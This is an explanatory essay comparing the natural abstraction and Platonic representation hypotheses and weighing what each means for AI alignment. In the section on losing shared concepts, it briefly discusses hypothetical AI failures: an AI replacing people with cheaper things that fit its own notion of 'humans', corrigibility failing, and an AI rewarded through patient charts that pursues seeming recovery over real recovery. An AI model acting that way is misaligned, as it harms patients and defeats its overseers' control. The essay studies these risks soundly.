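# The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in AI Alignment Debate

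## What the two hypotheses say

The natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) and the Platonic representation hypothesis (PRH) are both conjectures that learning systems with quite different designs and experience should still arrive at similar internal models, because they are modelling the same world. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the NAH. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who wanted to know what happens inside neural networks as they grow, proposed the PRH in May 2024.

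Alignment researchers care about both hypotheses because they bear on whether an advanced AI will think in concepts that people can recognise. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to look after its patients. The instruction relies on concepts like "patient", "pain" and "consent". If the system has formed roughly those concepts for itself, engineers can in principle find them inside it, check what it believes about them, and tie its goals to them. If it has instead formed concepts that no human language has words for, it may predict what happens on the ward very well, but nobody can tell whether its nearest equivalent of "patient" is what the doctors mean. Philosophers call the set of concepts a mind uses to model the world its ontology. The dispute is about how much the ontologies of humans and AI systems will overlap.

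### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth came to the subject from biology and financial markets. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he explained that biologists describe a bacterium as gathering information and pursuing sugar, but their working models of the cell are big tangles of chemical dynamics in which nothing corresponds to a goal or a belief. Neural networks present the same difficulty. He wanted a principled way to get from the low-level description to the high-level one, and that led him to abstraction, which means discarding nearly all the detail of a thing while keeping what is relevant to other things.

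His example was the water bottle on the table during the interview. It contains roughly a mole of particles (6 × 10²³), yet six numbers are enough to specify its position and orientation, and a loose lid adds only a few more. Someone across the room who wants to know whether the bottle is about to roll off the table needs those few numbers, and the jostling of individual molecules makes no difference at that distance.

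In April 2021 Wentworth turned this thought into a hypothesis, in the post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and split it into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can carry the information that is relevant far away.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in ordinary thought and language.
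3. Convergence: minds of many different designs learn and use approximately the same summaries.

In the bottle example, the first claim is that the six numbers suffice. The second is that the English word "bottle" refers to the same object that those numbers summarise. The third is that a warehouse robot, or a visiting alien that had to deal with bottles, would also treat the bottle as one thing with a position, and would not group its top half with the air above it.

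"Far away" here covers later times as well as distant places. Wentworth's post gives the example of balls bouncing around in a sealed box. Tiny uncertainties about their starting positions grow with every collision, until nobody could say where any particular ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and they are the only facts about the starting state that still help with prediction later. Physicists use these same quantities in the ideal gas law. Wentworth thinks much of the world works like this, with noise destroying all but a small part of the information.

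In 2021 Wentworth wrote that the summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use, but a year later he told AXRP that people use them "for the most part". The phrase "a wide variety" of minds is also vague. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked which class of agents he had in mind, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not cover this yet. The hypothesis does not require every mind to use every natural abstraction, since people who have never encountered snow have no concept of it. It is better read as the claim that different minds draw on a common stock of concepts.

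Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical and the third as partly mathematical, to be settled by theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions. In 2021 he had neither the theorems nor the tools for the experiments. He hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would take any environment as input and output the abstractions present in it. The hypothesis would pass its main test if the algorithm, applied to the real world, returned recognisable human concepts. He has since recast the idea in terms of natural latents, inferred quantities that meet two precise conditions set out in *Natural Latents* (2025).

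### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different data and with different objectives. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know the outside world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. In this analogy, the networks are the prisoners, and photographs and sentences are the shadows. A photograph of an apple and a sentence about an apple both get their content from apples, so on this view a network that has modelled enough photographs and another that has modelled enough text should recover the same structure.

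"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" claims that networks are becoming more alike, and that what they are coming to share is a model of the world rather than a common quirk of their design or data. The paper's experiments mostly concern the first claim. Its case for the second relies more on mathematics.

The experiments compare networks' representations of their inputs. When a network processes an image or a sentence, each layer of artificial neurons produces a list of numbers, one for each neuron. That list is the network's representation of the input. It works like a set of coordinates, placing the input at a point in a space that can have thousands of dimensions. Inputs that the network treats as similar are near each other. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model in which "dog" is near "pet" and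 "furry" and far from "molasses".

Researchers compare how two networks arrange their representations, rather than comparing their lists number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and the seventh neuron in one network has no special relation to the seventh in the other. For example, if "apple" lies closer to "orange" than to "lorry" in a language model, they check whether a picture of an apple lies closer to a picture of an orange than to one of a lorry in a vision model. The more often such comparisons match, the more "aligned" the two representations are, in a sense unrelated to AI safety.

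Huh and colleagues measured this with a mutual nearest-neighbour score. Suppose a collection contains 1,024 photographs, each with a caption, and take one of the pairs, say a lighthouse. The vision model has placed all the photographs in its space, so one can list the ten that lie closest to the lighthouse photograph. The language model has placed all the captions, and one can list the ten closest to the lighthouse caption. If three pairs appear on both lists, the score for the lighthouse is 3/10, or 0.3. In general, with A(i) and B(i) for the two networks' lists of the k nearest neighbours of input i:

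score(i) = (number of items in both A(i) and B(i)) / k

The score for the two networks is the fraction of neighbours they share, averaged over all inputs. If half of the 1,024 pairs had one shared neighbour out of ten and the other half had two, the networks would score 0.15. Identical arrangements score 1. Two unrelated networks would still occasionally share a neighbour by chance. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) puts the score expected from chance at k/n, where k is the number of neighbours considered for each input and n is the number of inputs. For ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, that is about 0.0098.

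The result depends on the choice of measure. Huh and colleagues first tried a better-known one, centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, near and far. It showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same type. They defend switching measures by arguing that two networks don't need to agree about precisely how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. This is reasonable, but it means the main result concerns agreement about close neighbours. When they varied the size of the neighbourhood in a related measure, the trend was clear for small neighbourhoods and became less conclusive as the neighbourhoods grew.

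### The 2024 experiments

The first experiment compared 78 vision models with each other. They ranged from small networks trained on synthetic images to large transformers, and one was untrained, with random weights. The experiment tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. It then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Models that solved many tasks resembled each other closely, while weak ones varied much more.

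This is suggestive, but the models differed in more than competence. Dozens were small networks of one design, many of them trained on unusual images, and some of the scatter among weak models may reflect their training data.

People who cite the PRH usually have the second experiment in mind, because its networks had learned from different kinds of data. It used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and, by Quanta Magazine's count, five vision models and 11 language models of various sizes. The authors fed the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then compared the neighbours, again with k = 10. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should correspond to which layer of the other, so they computed scores for pairs of layers and took the highest.

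The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models were also closer to the language models. CLIP models scored higher than the others, as expected, because they were trained on images and text together. Language models that were closer to vision also tended to do better at common-sense reasoning and school mathematics problems.

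The highest score in this comparison was only 0.16, though a reader who hears that vision and language models "converge" could easily expect a score much closer to 1. A score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance level, so the agreement is not due to chance, but it means that the two networks shared fewer than two of a typical input's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues ask whether 0.16 shows strong alignment with noise making up the rest, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain, and they leave the question open. The trend in the scores is therefore much better evidence for the PRH than their level.

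The scores may be low partly because captions leave out so much of what a picture shows. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested this on pictures with very detailed descriptions, which a language model shortened to various lengths. More detailed captions gave higher scores, so some of the gap comes from the captions rather than the networks, though the test doesn't show how much.

These results are from 2024, and the models tested are now several generations old. Koepke et al. and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) have since re-tested the results and reached narrower conclusions.

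### Why networks might converge, and on what

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks pushes networks towards the same ones. Bigger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and more strongly as they grow, making them less likely to fit the data in one of many complicated ways.

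None of this yet explains why the common endpoint should be a model of reality. For that the authors offer a small piece of mathematics. Imagine a world made of discrete events, some of which tend to occur close together in time. A contrastive learner is a network that learns by telling pairs of observations that occurred together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such learner arranges its observations so that the similarity between any two, a and b, equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant:

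PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. If red and orange occur together twice as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 2. Suppose that every event produces one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share a picture or a sentence. Then pictures co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do sentences. A learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on text must therefore end up with the same similarities.

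"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests this on real data using colour. It derives one arrangement of colours from how often two colours appear in nearby pixels in photographs, and another from how language models represent 20 colour words. Both roughly match the layout of colours in human perception.

The proof depends on the one-to-one assumption, which routinely fails in the real world. No sentence fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see what picture would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech," an example that *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* credits to a reviewer. For such cases, the paper suggests a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two representations align only up to the amount of information their inputs share. It also concedes that robotics had not shown comparable convergence at the time of writing, and that a system built for one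 narrow job, such as predicting protein structures, may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality at large. Finally, it acknowledges that people in AI often try to build machines that reason as humans do, which could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. This last concession seems to me the most damaging for anyone hoping to learn about future AI systems, because the convergence would then result partly from the builders' goals.

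### How the hypotheses are related

The MIT paper does not cite Wentworth, and he is also missing from the list of similar arguments on Huh and colleagues' project page, which starts with Plato and ends with work from 2024. People in AI safety have drawn the connection. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a review of safety research agendas, lists the PRH paper among that agenda's outputs, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, calls the PRH the "academic relative" of Wentworth's idea. The two hypotheses are clearly similar, but they differ in which minds they cover, what those minds are supposed to share, and the place of humans in each.

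The NAH covers a wide variety of minds, whatever they are made of, and would apply to aliens. The PRH is about neural networks, and the argument for it covers only those that perform well on many tasks.

According to Wentworth, minds share concepts, which are particular low-dimensional summaries, like the position of a bottle. The PRH concerns the pattern of similarities among inputs. A high neighbour score would show that two networks group things alike, but it would not identify any concept in either. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, accepts the observations of convergence but objects to the Platonic framing on the related ground that the mathematics is purely relational.

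Human beings are part of the NAH by definition, because its second claim is about them. In the PRH they appear only as supporting evidence. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks' representations resemble brain activity, and they suggest that brains and machines face the same problem of extracting structure from sights and sounds. But finding that humans represent the world differently from networks would not refute the hypothesis.

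So the PRH could be true and the NAH false. Every large network might settle on the same accurate statistical model of the world, but the model might rely on thousands of interlocking regularities that no person has ever noticed and no short summary captures. The networks would then share a model that people couldn't understand. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* emphasizes a milder possibility, that similar learners under similar pressures may arrive at the same concepts because the learners are similar, and that the concepts might not survive a change of architecture or training. The convergence experiments would still have produced the same results, but this explanation would undermine both hypotheses, since each attributes the agreement to the world.

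The NAH could also be true and the PRH false, because networks could share the same concepts but differ on which ones are similar. Two networks could have the same concept of a bottle, with the same six numbers and the same boundary. One has learned from pictures and puts bottles next to vases and skittles, which have the same shape. The other has learned from text and puts them next to corks and wine. Their lists of neighbours might have nothing in common, so they would score zero on a concept they share completely.

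The PRH neither implies the NAH nor follows from it. Any support it gives the NAH is mainly for Wentworth's third claim, about convergence. To conclude that people can understand AI systems, one would also have to show that the networks' shared structure breaks down into compact concepts, and that people already have those concepts.

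## Wentworth's case that capable AIs will share human concepts

Wentworth argued that nearly all highly capable systems will end up using the same natural summaries of the world, in a discussion under *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), a post that attributes shared concepts to similarities between the minds that share them. To predict whether a water bottle will roll off a table, a mind could in principle simulate every particle in the bottle and get the right answer, but this might take exponentially large amounts of computing power or data. It could instead lump the top half of the bottle together with the air above it, which is efficient but leads to bad predictions. To reason both efficiently and correctly, Wentworth argued, the mind has to use natural summaries, such as the bottle's position.

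A weak or specialised system can manage with a few of these summaries, but a broadly capable one needs almost all of them. Two minds don't need the same senses to share concepts. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. The prediction that AIs will share human concepts is therefore strongest for the most capable AIs, which worry alignment researchers most.

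Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, points out that even a superintelligence could not keep predicting some systems in full detail, such as the particles bouncing around in a sealed box. It would be slightly uncertain about their starting state, so it would soon be left with the same few conserved quantities as a physicist.

Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. He told AXRP that there are something like 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, so finding the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have picked out apples as a likely thing to have a word for. This is good evidence that people share a stock of candidate concepts, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because babies also have similar brains.

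The argument from efficiency has a gap, because two minds might both be efficient and correct and still use different internal quantities. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a general version of this problem famous: two theories can agree on every observable prediction and have nothing in common internally. Wentworth is trying to find mathematical conditions under which efficient, correct minds must use the same internal quantities.

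### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a mind infers to explain what it observes. Let X1 and X2 be two observable parts of the world, and let Λ (lambda) be a latent variable. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

Mediation means that for anyone who knows Λ, X1 carries no further information about X2:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

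Redundancy means that either part is enough, by itself, to work out Λ. There are functions f1 and f2 such that

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) has an example in which both conditions hold exactly. An artist covers a sheet with random purple and green lines, then sends a friend a copy with only the green ones. The friend adds new purple lines at random. Redundancy holds because either picture shows all the green lines. Mediation holds because the pictures have only the green lines in common, so someone who knows those learns nothing about the purple lines in one picture from the purple lines in the other.

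Real cases usually satisfy mediation and redundancy only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The bias, Λ, is the probability of heads, and the two batches are X1 and X2. An observer who doesn't know the bias can use either batch to predict the other, since 700 heads in the first make about 700 likely in the second. Once the observer knows the bias, the first batch adds no information about the second, so the bias mediates exactly. It is approximately redundant, because either batch gives an estimate of it to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. If the true bias is 0.7, each batch will usually give an estimate between 0.67 and 0.73.

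Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short of exact redundancy in bits of entropy. Redundancy holds to within ε if H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X1 or X2, are both at most ε. An estimate of the coin's bias to within 0.03 still leaves its exact value open, and their worked calculation uses a cruder quantity, the side that came up more often in the first batch. The second batch almost always has the same majority side, and the exceptions occur mainly when the coin is nearly fair. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority side in the first, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin.

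### The translation theorem

The theorem concerns two minds, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2 but may explain them differently. Alice can stand for an AI and Bob for a person. Alice has a latent ΛA, and Bob has a latent ΛB, which represents a human concept. If X1 and X2 are independent given ΛA, and X1 and X2 each determine ΛB on their own, then ΛB is a function of ΛA. Anyone who knew that function and the value of Alice's latent could therefore work out the value of Bob's.

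Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams to prove the result for any number of observables. With two observables and discrete latents, the proof of the exact version takes only a few lines.

1. By redundancy, ΛB = f1(X1) = f2(X2). The equation f1(X1) = f2(X2) involves only observables. Alice and Bob agree about those, so it holds with probability 1 in Alice's model too.
2. Pick any value λ that Alice's latent can take. Given λ, X1 and X2 are independent. Then f1(X1) and f2(X2) are also independent, because each depends on only one of them.
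3. Let p be the probability, given λ, that f1(X1) equals some value v. The two functions always agree, so p is also the probability that both equal v. They are independent, so that probability is p × p. Hence p = p², and p must be 0 or 1.
4. Given λ, then, ΛB has only one possible value. Call it g(λ). It follows that ΛB = g(ΛA).

The idea behind the proof is that two quantities that always agree can be independent only if neither varies. Alice can model the two pictures however she likes, but if her latent accounts for everything they share, it includes the green lines, possibly along with much else.

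If Alice's latent and Bob's are both natural latents, the theorem applies in each direction, and each latent is a function of the other. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), another of Wentworth's posts, applies this to a neural network with messy internals that has learned to predict the rolls of a biased die. If a researcher finds activity in the network that, once known, makes one batch of rolls independent of the next, that activity must encode the die's bias, whatever else it encodes. If the researcher instead finds activity that either batch alone determines, the bias must determine it too, but the activity might carry less information than the bias, such as only how often the die shows a 1 or a 2.

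Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Alice could use X1 itself as her latent, since X1 and X2 are trivially independent given X1. Bob's concept would then translate only if X1 determines it. Alice could instead use X2, and then X2 would have to determine it. So a concept is guaranteed to translate into every such mind only if X1 and X2 each determine it on their own.

The approximate version turns this from a curiosity into something that might apply to real minds. If mediation holds to within ε_med and redundancy to within ε_red, then

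H(ΛB | ΛA) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Translation still works approximately when the two conditions are slightly violated. In the coin example, mediation is exact and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that Alice and Bob agree on predictions, with no comparable tolerance for differences. They can learn from different sources and disagree about the rest of the world, but they must give X1 and X2 the same joint probabilities. A small mismatch can sometimes break the guarantee, although Wentworth and Lorell have a different version that partly avoids the problem. People want advanced AI largely because it will predict things they can't. A nurse and an AI probably agree about whether the person in bed four today will be the same person tomorrow, so the theorem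 may well cover their concepts of that person. But they may not agree at all about who will develop sepsis.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into X1 and X2 in the same way, and Alice's latent must explain all of the connection between the two. Finally, a natural latent has to exist, and for many pairs of observables none does, even approximately. Wentworth expects everyday concepts such as "car" or "tree" to be structures made of several natural latents, and in 2024 he was still working out what those structures are.

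### What the theorems leave out about learners

The main objection to this programme predates the 2025 theorem but also applies to it. Lang, Jenner and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, pointed out that Wentworth's results are all about information, and that information theory doesn't describe how a mind encodes the information it has. They give the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles a message easily but is practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. Similarly, the function g that translates Alice's latent into Bob's exists, but it might take longer than the age of the universe to compute. An AI could contain the human concept of a patient in this sense without any engineer being able to find it.

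Lang, Jenner and Chan also noted that no theorem yet showed that learning systems acquire natural abstractions. The mathematics described summaries available in the world, but the idea that learners store those summaries was still an intuition.

Wentworth agreed about the encoding problem and said it was the main thing he had worked on for the past month. He had made a similar point in the AXRP interview, where he said that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and behave optimally with nothing but noise in the middle. He expected the missing structure to come instead from learning, which tends to favour solutions that still work after small changes to the system's parameters or its data. He thinks those solutions use natural abstractions. He also mostly accepted that several key claims lacked theorems, and admitted to having been "a bit overexcited"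 when he described one of them as basically proven.

Wentworth did not concede another criticism, that whether information is redundant depends on how the world is divided into parts. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of a central point, either particle's position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But if the same particles are described by their centre of mass and the distance between them, only the centre of mass reveals the side, and the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because influences travel locally and senses take in local patches of the world. One critic remained sceptical, since physicists routinely describe large groups of particles by a centre of mass and distances from it.

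*Natural Latents* has only a paragraph on what learners will do, and Wentworth and Lorell present it as intuition. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that mediates between two observables, so a system that predicts one from the other through a step with limited capacity should tend to represent it. It is also the largest quantity that every part reveals, so a system that must keep working when individual inputs fail should tend to track it. Both arguments are plausible for neural networks, which have limited capacity and noisy data, but neither shows that a network will store the quantity in a form that people can locate.

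By his own account, Wentworth still had no answer to the encoding objection of 2023 at the end of 2025. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, his latest annual statement, he writes that natural latents reveal much about which information has to pass between parts of a system, but "a lot less about how to represent it". He calls them a foothold, and his main effort has moved to finding the next one. He could keep studying physical systems, or he could train networks of several designs on real-world data, look for regularities in how they store what they have learned, and work back to the abstractions in the world. He describes this second route as wide open. Some readers doubt that any compact theory will be found. One compared the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on a great many separate ideas.

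### What alignment loses without shared concepts

In the June 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) looked for the one belief that explains most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity. Wentworth's best guess was the NAH, since Yudkowsky expects AI's internal concepts to be alien where it matters.

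Wentworth then asked what he would believe if he changed his mind on that single point. He imagined that people build superhuman agents with goals but can't translate human concepts faithfully into the agents' ontology. Giving an AI the whole of human values would then be impossible. So would getting it to follow instructions as people mean them, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. Corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown, would also be impossible unless that concept happened to be natural enough to survive translation. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and would replace people with anything that fit that version and needed fewer resources. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would produce only rough correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth writes that a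 99% probability of doom is reasonable in such a world.

If the NAH is basically right, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation into the AI's terms, and all of these methods are possible again. Wentworth claims only that they are possible, not that the problems are solved. He thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically correct about whether AIs will share human concepts.

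The pessimistic scenario is deliberately extreme. Wentworth says the realistic worry is that a translation exists but is very long, so builders would need great precision to instil it. Readers of the post still asked why an AI's private concepts would matter, since a superhuman AI could surely talk to people and work out what they mean by their words. Wentworth answered with a toy case, an AI that models everything directly as quantum fields. It contains perfect simulations of people and can predict what they will say. If told to improve a company in ways its owners would accept, it will do well by its own understanding of "company" and "accept". That understanding might match the owners' in every familiar case but differ in unfamiliar ones.

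Another participant in the discussion explained how this could happen. While a human overseer is present, the AI can predict that person's actual approval. When it acts unobserved, it has to predict what someone would have said, and it must use its own concepts to do so. The reader who pressed the objection hardest still thought the AI could be asked to use human definitions throughout. Wentworth regards the quantum AI as an illustration rather than a forecast.

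Even if an AI shares human concepts, the right one still has to be selected. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* pointed out that if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" probably is too. A capable AI will represent both, along with any number of combinations of the two. In a hospital, for example, the AI would have one concept for patients who are recovering and another for patients whose charts suggest recovery. If its trainers reward it based on the charts, the reward fits both concepts. The translation theorem doesn't help choose between them, because it only guarantees that the information is somewhere in the AI's model. The commenter expected the problem to be easy for a concept like "diamond" and much harder for human values.

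This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to give an AI its goals by rewarding good behaviour, but Wentworth doesn't hope to do it that way. When Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement was probably about whether machine learning can point an AI in an intended direction, Wentworth said that he doesn't expect it to either: "My hopes generally don't route through targeting via ML-style training." He would rather look inside a trained AI, find a suitable concept among those it already has, and connect the AI's planning machinery directly to it, an approach he calls retargeting the search. This avoids relying on reward to pick the concept, but whoever makes the connection still has to tell "good" from "seems good" by inspection, which requires the theory of encoding that Wentworth doesn't yet have.

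The planning machinery may not be so easy to redirect, either. A critic of the 2025 update asked what it would take to edit a person so that they spent decades on one chosen mathematics problem. The critic thought that, after a century or so of neuroscience, an edit might keep the person on the problem for ten minutes. Over years, though, the critic expected the person's habits, loyalties and curiosity to reassert themselves, because human values are spread through the whole mind rather than stored in one place. Another reader was more hopeful because people can plan well for goals they don't have, which suggests that the ability to plan is at least partly separate from the goals it serves.

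## The case that AI concepts will be alien or only partly shared

Wentworth can tie an AI's plans to a human concept only if the AI has that concept. His critics give several independent reasons to expect that the AI often won't have it, or that its version will match the human one only in familiar situations.

### Yudkowsky's argument from reflective concepts

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 "lethalities", his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 33, which Wentworth quotes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he claims that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He gave the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and thought researchers would probably find little in it that translated into human thinking, even if they could see past its enormous tables of numbers.

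Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the danger he has in mind. An AI that understood no human concepts couldn't learn about electrons from a physics textbook. It would have to redo centuries of experiments, which take time however fast it thinks, and it would be bad at manipulating people.

Yudkowsky made a narrower argument, which is much harder to answer, in a June 2024 comment on Wentworth's post. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because people use that concept only to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts when they are tied to action. A chair, for instance, is something to sit on, and a system without a body has little use for that. He expects the least overlap for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them.

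Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand." Whether a proof is easy depends partly on its length and structure, but also on the reader's memory and training. People tend to treat easiness as a property of the proof alone. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might have no such concept, because it has nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He adds that "easy to understand" may be general enough for an AI to have some equivalent after all.

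When a reader asked for more examples, the answer listed "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Someone objected to "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may say that a couple were never married, while their neighbour says they were. But they are applying different rules, and anyone can check the ceremonies and records that each rule refers to. Neither verdict depends on how the speaker's own mind works, so "marriage" is probably not reflective.

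Yudkowsky counts human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective, so the concepts most needed for alignment would be among those an AI is least likely to share. Another participant explained that values might be reflective because much of what people care about consists of their own mental states, such as happiness and pain, and because people also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, the goal of a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the universe would hardly refer to the robot at all.

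In the best reply in the thread, a participant noted that human behaviour depends on human minds too. An AI that deals with people has to predict their behaviour, and it can do so with little computation by treating them as pursuing goals. An efficient model of a hospital would therefore include something close to what its doctors and patients want. The participant also expected, with less confidence, that the AI would represent what people would come to value after more thought, much as someone watching a young cousin grow up can guess what the cousin will care about later.

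A sceptic pointed out that people's professed values often differ from the goals their behaviour suggests. Another participant replied that an AI has reason to model both, because people use their professed values to understand themselves. The participant compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a mathematics problem, which is easier for someone who knows the correct answer. The sceptic then agreed that a superintelligence would understand all this, and doubted only that human values give coherent guidance in circumstances very unlike any that people have faced. That would be a problem with human values rather than with the AI's concepts.

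The reply seems right about whether an AI will have these concepts. Easiness is a fact about people, so it is part of the environment for a mind surrounded by them, though not for a mind alone with rocks and electrons. But a weaker version of Yudkowsky's worry remains. An AI might keep human values in its model of people while judging its own plans by other concepts, much as an anthropologist can know the rules of a religion without living by them. The participant who made the reply saw no reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble human ones.

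### Different goals, different concepts

Yudkowsky's argument applies mainly to one class of concepts, but *Abstractions are not Natural*, by Alfred Harwood, extends the doubt to all concepts. Harwood asks what would count as a refutation of the NAH and works through ways two minds can fail to share a concept. A system with a black-and-white camera won't have the concept "blue". Someone from an isolated island won't have the concept "laptop". A tarantula would not acquire the concept "Bulgaria" even if it attended lectures on Bulgarian history. Defenders of the NAH can attribute the first failure to senses, the second to environment and the third to the limits of a spider's brain. Harwood objects that, with enough of these exclusions, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that similar minds think alike.

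In his most carefully controlled example, two systems play the same game with different goals. The game uses a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. Each system sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. When the game ends after a million steps, System A scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the 4-by-4 square inside it.

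Either system could get a perfect score of 36 with a separate rule for each pixel. But if training penalises long programs, A will do better with two rules, one for the top half and one for the bottom. B will also need only two, but one will cover the rim and the other the middle.

The two sets of concepts are unrelated. Ten of the 18 squares in the top half are on the rim, and so are ten of the 18 in the bottom half, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. Translating A's categories into B's would require going back to the individual pixels. Harwood did not train these systems, but his prediction of how they would turn out is hard to doubt.

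In a reply under the post, Wentworth accepted that minds should be expected to converge only if they deal with mostly the same environment. He denied that they need similar senses, but said that the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. Another reader mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak, and argued that deafblind people can use all the concepts that others use.

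Wentworth also denied that minds need similar constraints or goals to converge on the same abstractions. If systems that differed in these ways failed to converge, he wrote, that would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify NAH". His condition was that the environment, constraints and goals reward fairly general-purpose abilities, and that the systems acquire them. The abstractions of two such general systems should overlap almost completely, whereas a narrow system's goal may determine which natural abstractions it uses.

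The NAH still makes a prediction about narrow systems, because Wentworth thinks the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set. Two weak systems may use different abstractions from that set, but he doesn't expect concepts to vary continuously from one system to another.

By Wentworth's standard, the pixel game does not test the hypothesis, since a program of a few lines can get a perfect score. Restricting the hypothesis to general systems is fair, because people who worry about alien concepts have powerful AIs in mind. But it risks special pleading, since whenever critics produce two capable systems with different concepts, a defender could say that one of them wasn't general enough. To prevent this, someone would have to measure how general a system is without looking at which concepts it uses.

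Another commenter changed the game so that A and B play on the same board. A turns the top-left corner black and B turns it white again. To predict what B will do, A has to learn the difference between the rim and the middle, even though that difference doesn't affect A's own score. B's goal has become part of A's environment, just as human values are part of the environment of an AI that deals with people. But A needs B's concepts only while B can affect the board. An AI that no longer had to deal with people might have much less use for human concepts.

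Concepts from physics seem less dependent on the observer, but even they depend on the observer to some extent. In a conversation in February 2024, Wentworth considered someone who doesn't care about the pressure of a gas and wants to know only where one molecule will be. He said that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary. Nothing else that ordinary measurements can show about the gas now would help to predict the molecule's position much later.

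His questioner objected that the pressure gives no information about the molecule's position either. Wentworth replied that the limited precision of observers' measurements determines which facts they can track, and that they can choose only to discard even more information. He then agreed that natural abstractions depend on the observer in this way, since an observer with different senses would start from different information.

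Wentworth expects general intelligence to make this dependence matter less. He compares it to a board game in which players don't learn how to win until late in the game. Until then, they have to gather resources and information useful for many possible goals, so they learn many abstractions and pick up others as needed. Similarly, he thinks a person could still understand an AI that had come to care about patterns of molecules. This is plausible, but it makes the NAH a claim about the concepts capable minds eventually learn, and how much those concepts will still differ is an empirical question.

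### Convergence that breaks under optimisation

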